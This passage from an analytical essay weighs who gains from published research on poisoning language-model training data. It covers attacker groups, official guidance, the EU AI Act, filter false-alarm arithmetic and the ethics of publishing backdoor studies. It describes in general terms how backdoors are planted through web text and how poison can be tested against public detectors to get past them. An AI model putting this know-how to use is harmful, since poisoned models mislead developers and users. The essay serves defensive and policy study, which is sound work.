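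Such a government can employ its own researchers and repeat the published experiments in private, probably on larger models than most academics can afford. The literature saves it time and some failed attempts, but is less likely to contain anything it could not have discovered itself, except perhaps what defenders can detect. If the government regulates a developer, it can order changes to the model's answers without needing a hidden backdoor. Poisoning becomes useful when it wants to influence a model it does not openly control.

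### The public record of attacks

None of the sources discussed here documents a deployed language model that someone backdoored through its training data. ExecutiveGov's overview of threats to military AI describes laboratory experiments and manipulated retrieval but names no such case. For a review, Matsuoka looked for a longer chain of events ending in coordinated sabotage by AI agents and found no public example. Users did corrupt Microsoft's Tay chatbot after it was deployed, but they made it offensive to everybody and planted no hidden trigger.

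This record is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A successful backdoor stays hidden, outsiders cannot inspect commercial training data, and a company that found a backdoor might not announce it. Only activists and propagandists have acted openly enough for anyone to check how they used the research, so any comparison has to rely on what suppliers, insiders and governments could do with it.

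### The groups compared

The ratings in the table are judgements, based on the evidence above, of how much each group gains from the five kinds of information in published results. "Much" means that the group probably did not already know the information and can act on it. The exception is the activists' entry for feasibility, which reflects encouragement more than knowledge.

| Group | Feasibility | Cost | Persistence | Method | Materials | Main limit on the gain |
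|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-AI activists | Much | Little | Little | Little | Little | The 250-document result does not fit their aim |
| State propagandists | Some | Some | Some | Little | Little | They already have the volume |
| Marketers and advocates | Some | Some | Some | Little | Little | Search results respond faster |
| Uploaders of tampered models | Some | Little | Much | Much | Much | They have to attract users |
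| Data suppliers and contractors | Much | Much | Some | Much | Some | They cannot see the customer's training |
| Insiders | Some | Some | Much | Some | Some | They may already have the skill |
| States with access to a developer | Little | Some | Some | Little | Little | They can run their own experiments |

The hypothesis fits Poison Fountain well, because the project took its motivation from a study whose method it does not use. It fits other low-skill groups less well, because they may not have gained even a motive from the research. The Reddit group's trick does not draw on research on training, and the Pravda network was operating long before the best-known results came out.

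Artists are an exception because Nightshade, a finished program, gave people with no technical training a working poisoning method.

A usable published method helps groups with good access, but those with more resources of their own gain less from it. A government can pay for the experiments itself, and a skilled insider can work out much of the design. Data suppliers and people who upload tampered models are more likely to have access but no research budget, so they probably gain the most from published research.

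## What defenders changed after the disclosures

Published results are worth less to an attacker if defenders have already acted on them. UK AISI released the 250-document study partly to "spur others to take defensive action". But measures that look like responses to a study may predate it. ExecutiveGov describes the 250-document result and then presents an American guidance sheet and a White House plan as steps the government took because it recognised the risk. The sheet dates from May 2025, the plan from July and the study from October.

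### Official guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote the guidance sheet, *AI Data Security* (2025), jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The sheet imposes no duties. In its announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

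The agencies wrote the sheet mainly for organisations that use AI systems, but they also address the people who build datasets and models. Their advice on web data closely follows the 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues, which they cite. They repeat its prices for expired domains and recommend its remedies, including hashes for listed files and a delay for review before Wikipedia releases copies of its content. They are less careful than the researchers when they write that analysis "demonstrated" that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues had only estimated this figure, and they expected a real attacker to fall well short of it.

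The agencies have less to offer for crawled web pages, because no trusted original exists to compare them with. They suggest relying on consensus, for instance by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker who controls one site, but it would work less well against the Pravda network of 190 or more websites, unless the developer could tell that they belonged together. The agencies advise organisations that cannot check their data to avoid web-crawled datasets for now. They decline to prescribe filtering methods for developers of large models, calling this kind of filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

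Two other recommendations work poorly against backdoors. The agencies want buyers to ask suppliers to certify formally that a dataset or model is free from known compromised data. This wouldn't rule out a backdoor, because the supplier might not have found it or might lie. The agencies also advise operators to watch for changes in a system's performance. They write that gradual change suggests real-world inputs have drifted away from the training data, while abrupt change suggests an attack. But a backdoor causes neither kind of change until someone uses the trigger.

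The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues draws on more of the research than the sheet does, although NIST (2025) published it two months earlier. It cites the sleeper agents paper as evidence that a backdoor in a supplied model can survive the customer's own safety training. It also describes the attack through expired domains and recommends hashes against it. It suggests looking for backdoors in a model's internal features and designing applications as if the model can't be trusted, so that a bad output can do only limited damage. Hu and colleagues later favoured a similar approach for agents. NIST describes the taxonomy as voluntary guidance.

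The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, is also voluntary. It lists data poisoning among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. The government wants to use the code to help create a global standard through ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body.

### European law

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main provisions on poisoning do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, which include hiring software and many medical devices. The Act's fifteenth article, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires the security of these systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It requires the same for model poisoning, which it describes as manipulation of pre-trained components, but it sets no test that a system has to pass.

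The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect and clean data, consider where it came from, and keep it free of errors "to the best extent possible". The article does not mention poisoning, and a dataset without errors can still be poisoned. The number lists that passed on a preference for owls contained no mistakes, and a reviewer would have found nothing false in the brief answers used for Phantom Transfer.

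These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law.

From December 2027, a company that sells a program for sorting job applications, built on another company's language model, will have to consider whether anyone has poisoned that model. It cannot see the training data, which the company that trained the model holds. It can question its supplier and run a backdoor scanner, but the scanners tested so far miss some backdoors and have been tried on few clean models.

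That company falls under separate rules for general-purpose models. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis by Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), identifies shortcomings in the robustness and cybersecurity provisions for both kinds of system. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), which developers can choose to sign, gives more detail. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists the four measures against insiders that the code requires: checking the backgrounds of people with access to unreleased models, training staff to recognise insider threats, isolating models in test environments, and checking training data for signs of tampering.

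The last measure is the most direct instruction to a leading developer in any of these documents. Its place among the insider measures suggests the drafters were thinking of someone inside the company altering data. A poisoned web page that a crawler collects in the normal way shows no sign of tampering. The code also leaves room for a broader check because, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable can filter and clean its training data as one way of reducing them.

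### What developers disclose

The safety policies of leading developers focus on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development or deployment, evaluations that bring out a model's full abilities, and internal and external oversight. A developer could do all of this without checking its training data for poison, and a capability evaluation would miss most backdoors.

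Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* states that the company is implementing two standards for secure software development and two-party controls, under which no one can make a sensitive change alone. It says such practices make it possible to trace a released model back to the company that developed it. They should also make it harder for a lone employee to tamper with a training run. But they record the history of the model and its software, so a poisoned page from the open web would pass through a secure pipeline like any other page. The statement is also a policy and does not measure how much tampering the controls would stop.

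OpenAI's training summary for GPT-5.5 describes filters for quality and safety. These filters could remove some poison by accident, but outsiders cannot run them to measure how much. None of the sources discussed here shows whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind screens pretraining data specifically for poison, how they vet data suppliers for it, or whether they search finished models for backdoors they did not plant themselves.

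Open projects are easier to judge. The tools behind Dolma 3, the corpus used for the open OLMo models, are public, so the researchers who studied web comments could test them. They found no significant difference in how often pages passed the filters when the original comments were replaced with poisoned ones. This is a poor result for the defence, but the large companies have not offered any measured effect. The test is slightly unfair to Dolma's developers, who designed the filters to improve text quality, not to catch an attacker.

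The evidence of change is better for a later stage of training, where Anthropic has used inoculation prompting on its production models. The technique limits emergent misalignment from any source, including accidents. However, it does not screen the data, and the problem with Claude Opus 4.7 shows that harmful data can still get through.

### Looking for 250 documents among 200 million

Poisoned documents are difficult to filter out because even an accurate filter can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose a developer has 200 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. A filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 200,000 clean ones. Only about one in 890 of those would be poisoned. At a minute each, one person would need more than a year and a half of full-time work to read all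 the flagged documents.

The table shows how this changes with the false-alarm rate, if the filter still catches 225 of the 250.

| False-alarm rate | Clean documents flagged | Share of flagged documents that are poisoned | Time to read them at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000,000 | 0.01% | 33,300 hours |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 0.1% | 3,340 hours |
| 0.01% | 20,000 | 1.1% | 337 hours |
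| 0.001% | 2,000 | 10% | 37 hours |

Even in the last row, nine out of ten alarms are false. The part of FineWeb built from just two crawls contains more than 443 million documents, so 200 million is a modest number.

The developer could delete everything the filter flags without reading it. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this would remove very little genuine data, and only 25 poisoned documents would remain. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 were too few at every model size. False alarms therefore make an attack hard to discover, but a developer may still be able to block it. However, the developer would never learn that anyone attacked, so it couldn't trace the source or warn other companies. The filter may also remove a disproportionate amount of one kind of genuine text, as FineWeb's filters did with technical documentation.

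The 90% is the least realistic number in the example. LightShed did better against Nightshade, but its designers could train it using the attacker's tool, and the informed filter in the Phantom Transfer experiments caught hardly any of the poison.

NIST reviews several older data-cleaning methods, which help explain why poisoned data is hard to remove. One method excludes a training example if adding it makes the model less accurate. This can catch poison that does general damage, but it misses backdoors because they don't reduce ordinary accuracy, and retraining a large language model once per document would be infeasible. Another method, activation clustering, runs the training data through a model and groups the examples by their activations, to see whether the poisoned ones form a separate group. According to NIST, cleaning works better when the attacker controls a fairly large share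 of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. In the 250-document attack, the poisoned share was extremely small.

Most of these methods were also designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. A more basic obstacle, according to NIST, is that defenders cannot tell a backdoor from a natural pattern in the data without assuming something about the attack. A filter designer therefore has to guess, for example, that the planted pattern is unusually strong, and the filter fails when the guess is wrong.

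### Deduplication and provenance records

Deduplication removes repeated text by comparing documents, or fingerprints of them, and keeping one copy. The agencies behind the joint sheet recommend it mainly because repetition distorts what a model learns. It might also reduce the influence of state propaganda, since Waight and colleagues found a lot of copied state-media text in one open corpus. Deduplication had no effect on the estimate for poisoned web comments, probably because each comment was on a different page.

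Provenance records are a more ambitious defence. In the version the agencies recommend, a developer signs a dataset cryptographically when it arrives. Each later change goes into the database as a new entry, signed by the person who made it, so nobody can quietly overwrite the original. The software checks the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database.

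Signing data on arrival and recording its source should work well against an intruder or employee who later edits it in storage. It does nothing about poison already in the data when it arrives, which also gets a valid signature. If someone later discovers a backdoor, a technique NIST calls poison forensics can trace the attack to the training examples responsible, and the record would show which supplier or website they came from. That could deter a supplier who expects to be identified, but identification requires someone to find the backdoor first.

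The published performance figures for provenance are mostly about cost, such as the many harmless pictures that a strict hash check would discard.

### More clean data

Later research has weakened the case for one piece of official advice. The joint sheet recommends adding clean data during training to "outnumber" the poisoned samples, so that the model "forgets" them, provided the poisoned examples are few. Five months later, the 250-document study showed that a simple backdoor can work even when the poisoned examples are few and the dataset is much larger. Clarke and colleagues then found cases in which clean data made a backdoor stronger.

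The advice is still reasonable for some other kinds of poison. Clean data weakens the false associations Nightshade creates, and it probably dilutes attempts to shift a model's opinions. An organisation that followed the sheet would gain some protection against propaganda but almost none against a simple backdoor, and it would have no way of knowing which it faced.

Defenders can also train a poisoned model further on clean data. Ordinary training of this kind has a mixed record against backdoors, as the 250-document study and the Llama replication both found. Training aimed at the planted behaviour works far better, but the defender must know what the attacker planted.

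Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. The 250 poisoned documents can reach at most 250 parts, so with 501 parts the untouched models would always be in the majority. But each model would learn from only 0.2% of the data, far too little for a useful language model. A weaker version with three parts might be practical. If the poisoned documents were spread evenly, each part would contain about 83, fewer than the 100 that failed in the pretraining experiments. This is an extrapolation from those experiments, not a test of the defence, and three models each trained on a third of the data would still be worse than one trained on all of it.

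### Which changes a disclosure caused

The table grades the main changes by their link to the disclosures. A change is clearly caused by a disclosure if the people who made it cite the research or acted on a warning from the researchers. It is plausibly linked if it came after the disclosure and addresses the same weakness. It is unrelated if it came before the disclosure or follows from general security practice.

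| Change | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes in six of ten large image datasets | Clearly caused | Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers and proposed the fix |
| Advice on hashes and Wikipedia copies in the joint sheet | Clearly caused | The agencies cite the same paper |
| NIST's warning that backdoors can survive safety training | Clearly caused | NIST cites the sleeper agents paper |
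| The UK's voluntary code | Plausibly linked | It followed both papers and names data poisoning |
| The check for tampering in the EU code | Plausibly linked | It followed both papers but is aimed at insiders |
| Inoculation prompting at Anthropic | Plausibly linked | It limits emergent misalignment, including accidental cases |
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Unrelated | The Commission's 2021 draft already named data poisoning |
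| Two-party controls at Anthropic | Unrelated | They are a general security measure |
| Screening of pretraining data at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No judgement possible | The companies' public statements do not show what changed |

Two of the three clear cases are changes to voluntary guidance. The third, the addition of hashes, changed what happens when somebody downloads a dataset, but three large datasets released afterwards did not include them.

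None of the clear cases of defenders responding to a disclosure involves the 250-document study, although it received far more attention than the 2023 paper. All the official guidance described here is older than the study. EU legislators amended Article 10 nine months after the study came out, but the new text still does not mention poisoning, and the same amendment delayed the duties in Article 15. The study may have had less effect because Souly and colleagues had no tested filter to recommend, whereas Carlini and colleagues could approach ten maintainers with an easy fix for a specific flaw. The organisations best placed to build such a filter are also companies that keep their data pipelines secret.

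Those companies may have done more than they have announced. Anthropic co-wrote the 250-document study, so it can hardly have overlooked it. It publishes its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with redactions, partly to avoid giving attackers too much information about its current protections. That is a sensible reason to keep a filter's rules secret, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from distinguishing a company with strong defences against poisoning from one with none. All full-time Anthropic employees receive the unredacted roadmap, so the redactions do less to keep information from insiders, who have better access to training data than almost anyone.

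A developer could publish test results without publishing its filters. For example, it could run the test that Zhang and colleagues proposed, using its own harmless backdoors, and report how many of the planted documents its filters caught and how many backdoors survived post-training. An attacker would learn roughly how good the defences were, but not how to get past them.

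## The authors' reasons for publishing, tested against the record

Souly and colleagues, along with their employers, gave several reasons for publishing the 250-document study besides motivating defenders. Testing those reasons requires more than checking whether defenders have reacted so far.

### When publication helps attackers or defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers such a test. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages for fear of misuse. OpenAI's critics borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving the maker time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that this works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Locks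 are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete fix was to replace the whole system.

In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply a result but not enough to discover it. Data suppliers and people who upload tampered models probably belong there. Who falls in the zone also depends on what researchers release, since code mostly helps less skilled attackers and trained models help those who cannot afford the training.

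In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders, and also whether more people will work on a fix, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to spread. They tentatively conclude that publication reduces security in a significant fraction of AI cases. They leave out publication's other benefits, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion alone does not justify secrecy.

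Their pessimism comes largely from attacks that exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. Poisoning targets a technical process that a limited number of developers control, so a good filter could spread quickly. However, no one has demonstrated a filter that reliably catches a few hundred poisoned documents.

### The attacker commits first

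Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Someone attacking a finished chatbot can try a prompt, see what happens and try another. A poisoner has to write the text without knowing how the model will be trained, and the developer can later examine that text with tools that did not exist when the poisoner wrote it.

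Acting after the attacker gives the defender an advantage in a single attack on a single model. The advantage shrinks over several attacks, because the poisoner can test new material on public detectors before posting it for the next model. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a generator of fake news articles that came with its own detector. When its developers used the detector to remove the articles it could recognise, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor also lets the attacker act after the defender, by changing the program that the agent downloads.

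Inspecting training data can miss the poison. Searching a large corpus for 250 poisoned documents produces mostly false alarms, and Bouaziz and colleagues taught models secrets that did not appear in the training text.

The developer then has to repair the model, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* warns that this may mean retraining from scratch. Hu and colleagues' computing records show that pretraining their 4B model took 16 processors four and a half days, or about 1,730 processor-hours, while all three post-training stages together took about 100. A developer who finds poison in the post-training data therefore has to repeat at most 6% of the computation, while a clean restart after finding it in the pretraining data means repeating all of it.

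Pretraining computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a model with 520 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens would need about 25 million processor-hours on the same hardware. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $50 million. A leading company could afford this, unlike a university, but it would also lose time and would probably first try blocking the planted behaviour or training against it. Someone who downloads another developer's model usually cannot even inspect the pretraining data.

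### Access and the number of documents

Anthropic also argues that the result is less useful to attackers than to defenders, because attackers were already limited mainly by getting material into the training data, not by the exact number of documents. Yet in the same post it describes creating 250 documents as trivial compared with creating millions, and says this makes the attack far more accessible. Lowering the number would not make the attack much more accessible if the number had hardly mattered to attackers.

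Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks, who co-wrote the study, also treated the number as important. The Independent quotes them as writing that it would be "relatively easy" for an attacker to create 250 poisoned Wikipedia articles. The attacker would also have to keep the articles online until someone copies them into a training set, which may be harder.

Which view is right depends on the attacker's access. A supplier who delivers a dataset directly can include 250 poisoned documents or many more, so the number matters mainly for avoiding detection. By the HalfLife estimate, a stranger posting comments would have to try about 187,000 pages to place 250 documents, and about 116 million to poison 0.1% of the 13B model's data, the share that earlier researchers had studied. For this attacker, the study reduced the apparent work from an unrealistic amount to a large one. Anthropic's argument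 therefore fits suppliers better than the people who write websites and blog posts, whom its announcement mentions first.

No one has tested Anthropic's idea that an attacker with one page guaranteed to enter the training data could make that page longer. To hold as much text as the 250 documents, the page would need 420,000 tokens, about the length of several novels, and some developers' filters reject pages that are too long.

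### Attacks that were already known

Souly and colleagues say in their ethics statement that their attacks already existed in the literature and that others had argued that poisoning pretraining data was practical. Both statements are accurate. The gibberish backdoor came from Zhang and colleagues, so the method gave attackers little that was new. But the number of documents was new, and it was the study's main result.

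Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should never justify publishing a paper by how little it adds to earlier work. Every paper adds only a little, so a field could publish something dangerous in steps that each look harmless. They suggest asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

The objection is especially strong here because the earlier publications that made the new one seem less risky were partly the work of the same people. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on both the 250-document study and the earlier one by Zhang and colleagues. Carlini also led the 2023 work on poisoning web datasets, which the ethics statement cites as evidence that poisoning is practical. The older papers would have remained available even if the 2025 paper had been withheld, so the reason has some force as a defence of publishing that paper, but it cannot justify the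 line of research as a whole.

### No end-to-end attack and no released code

Souly and colleagues also noted that they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic post-training, but they listed survival through post-training and backdoors in agents among the questions for future research. A year later, Hu and colleagues, again including Rando and Carlini, showed that a backdoor planted through pretraining text could survive in a finished agent.

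Shevlane and Dafoe had advised researchers to judge a paper by the work likely to follow it. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, some people objected that its text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but research soon began to remove that limitation. The missing end-to-end attack was a similar limitation, and the authors had named it as the next thing to study. Part of that limitation remains, because Hu and colleagues put the poison into the dataset themselves.

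Releasing no code or data gave less protection than it might seem to, because Anthropic's post describes how the team built each poisoned document in enough detail for a programmer to make more. An attacker who posts text on the web also does not need the team's training code, because the model's developer does the training.

Of the missing materials, the poisoned models would have helped defenders most, though the ethics statement mentions only code and data. Most public models for testing detectors got their backdoors through fine-tuning, which can make the backdoors easier to find. Training one 13B replacement model would take roughly 15,000 processor-hours, by the same rule as before. For this attack, keeping the models secret probably hurts defenders more than attackers, since a model that writes gibberish is of little use to a criminal.

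### The agent study's release

Neither of the last two reasons applies to the agent study. Hu and colleagues show that the attack survives post-training, and they link to their code on the first page, print sample poisoned documents and list their training settings. They also could not say that the attack was already known, because they present it as the first of its kind.

Their paper has no ethics statement and gives no reason for releasing the code. The discussion does explain why the finding matters to developers, who cannot assume that post-training will undo the effects of poisoned pretraining data. That is a good reason to publish the finding, but a developer can start checking an agent's commands without the code.

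A separate argument for releasing the code is that other researchers can now test defences on the same training process, which Hu and colleagues did not do. The whole process for the 4B agent took about 1,830 processor-hours, or around $3,700 at the price assumed above, so a university group could afford to repeat it, but so could a criminal group. Criminals could use the code to measure which poison survives post-training before posting any. This would partly offset the disadvantage of having to commit first, which was the main argument for publishing the 250-document study.

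Other researchers have given reasons for publishing, though not always strong ones. *Poison with Style* (2026) describes an attack on models that write code. Its ethics statement admits a "genuine concern" about misuse but argues that exposing the weakness raises awareness and speeds up work on defences. The paper does not explain why defenders would gain more than attackers, and the same argument could be made for publishing almost any attack.

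*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* describes an experiment that posted nothing on real sites, to avoid harming them and their users. This precaution made the experiment safe but did not reduce the risk from publishing its results. The researchers released their analysis code, which could help a developer test whether a new filter works and help an attacker find text that gets past an old one.

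### A worked example

An attack through web text succeeds only if the poison enters the training data, the model learns the behaviour, the behaviour survives later training, and nobody detects or blocks it:

P(success) = P(access) × P(learning) × P(survival) × P(escape)

Each probability assumes the attack has passed the earlier stages. The numbers in the table are invented and show only how the published findings could affect the result.

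| Factor | Before publication | Attackers use the findings | Defenders respond too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Learning | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Survival | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Escape from detection | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Success | 0.18% | 3.6% | 0.2% |

Publication helps attackers choose a better attack, though it does not make any given attack work better. In the second column of numbers, attackers have learned from the 250-document study roughly how much poison a simple backdoor needs, which raises the chance of learning. They have also learned from the agent study which kind of poison lasts, which raises the chance of survival. Together these changes make an attack 20 times as likely to succeed.

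Defenders have trouble lowering the same two factors, because they do not know what the attacker has planted. In the last column they lower the other two instead. The work on web comments leads them to strip comments from pages before training, which reduces access. The agent study leads them to block unapproved commands, which makes it harder for the attack to escape detection. (The work on comments could also help an attacker plan, which the example leaves out.)

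The effect of publication also depends on how many people attempt an attack. Suppose, without publication, ten attackers would each make one attempt, and one of them has already discovered the better method. Publication gives the method to everyone and encourages ten more people to try, as the 250-document study encouraged the founders of Poison Fountain.

| Situation | Attempts | Expected successes |
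|---|---|---|
| No publication | 10 | 0.05 |
| Publication, no response | 20 | 0.72 |
| Publication, comments stripped | 20 | 0.18 |
| Publication, comments stripped and commands blocked | 20 | 0.04 |

With these numbers, publication reduces the harm only if defenders take both measures. If five of the ten attackers had already known the method, the first row would rise to 0.19, and stripping comments alone would be enough to keep publication from increasing the harm. The case for publishing therefore depends heavily on how much attackers already know and what developers do in private, neither of which outsiders can observe.

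### What other ways of publishing would have cost defenders

Full release withholds nothing from defenders, but it also better equips attackers. Releasing the poisoned models from the 250-document study would probably have been worth that risk. Full release is harder to justify for the agent study, because its code lets an attacker rehearse a harmful attack with few resources.

Withholding the agent study's code would have slowed other researchers somewhat, but they could have rebuilt most of the training process from the published settings and the open-source programs that Hu and colleagues name. The team could also have shared the code on request, as LightShed's developers did. Sharing on request slows down independent researchers whom the team does not know, and someone has to decide which requests to trust.

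Giving some developers a few weeks' notice before publication does defenders little harm, though developers who aren't notified have to wait. Prior notice suited the 2023 work on image datasets better than the 250-document study, because the datasets had few maintainers to notify and the later result potentially affected everyone who trains on web text. The 250-document study's ethics statement mentions no prior notice. Anthropic, as a co-author, knew the result before its competitors could read it. Notice would have been more useful before the agent study, because companies that sell agents could have added checks on risky commands before the code came out.

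A delay would have been harder to justify for the 250-document study. Software researchers often wait about a month for a patch, according to an example in Shevlane and Dafoe's paper, but a month is too short to develop a filter and retrain a large model. If Souly and colleagues had waited for a proven filter, their study might still be unpublished. Meanwhile, defenders would have gone on believing that a growing dataset protected them, with less reason to question the official advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones.

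Hu and colleagues could have published the agent study at once and its code some months later. Developers would still have had the warning and the advice to check commands, and only researchers who wanted to test defences on the same models would have had to wait.
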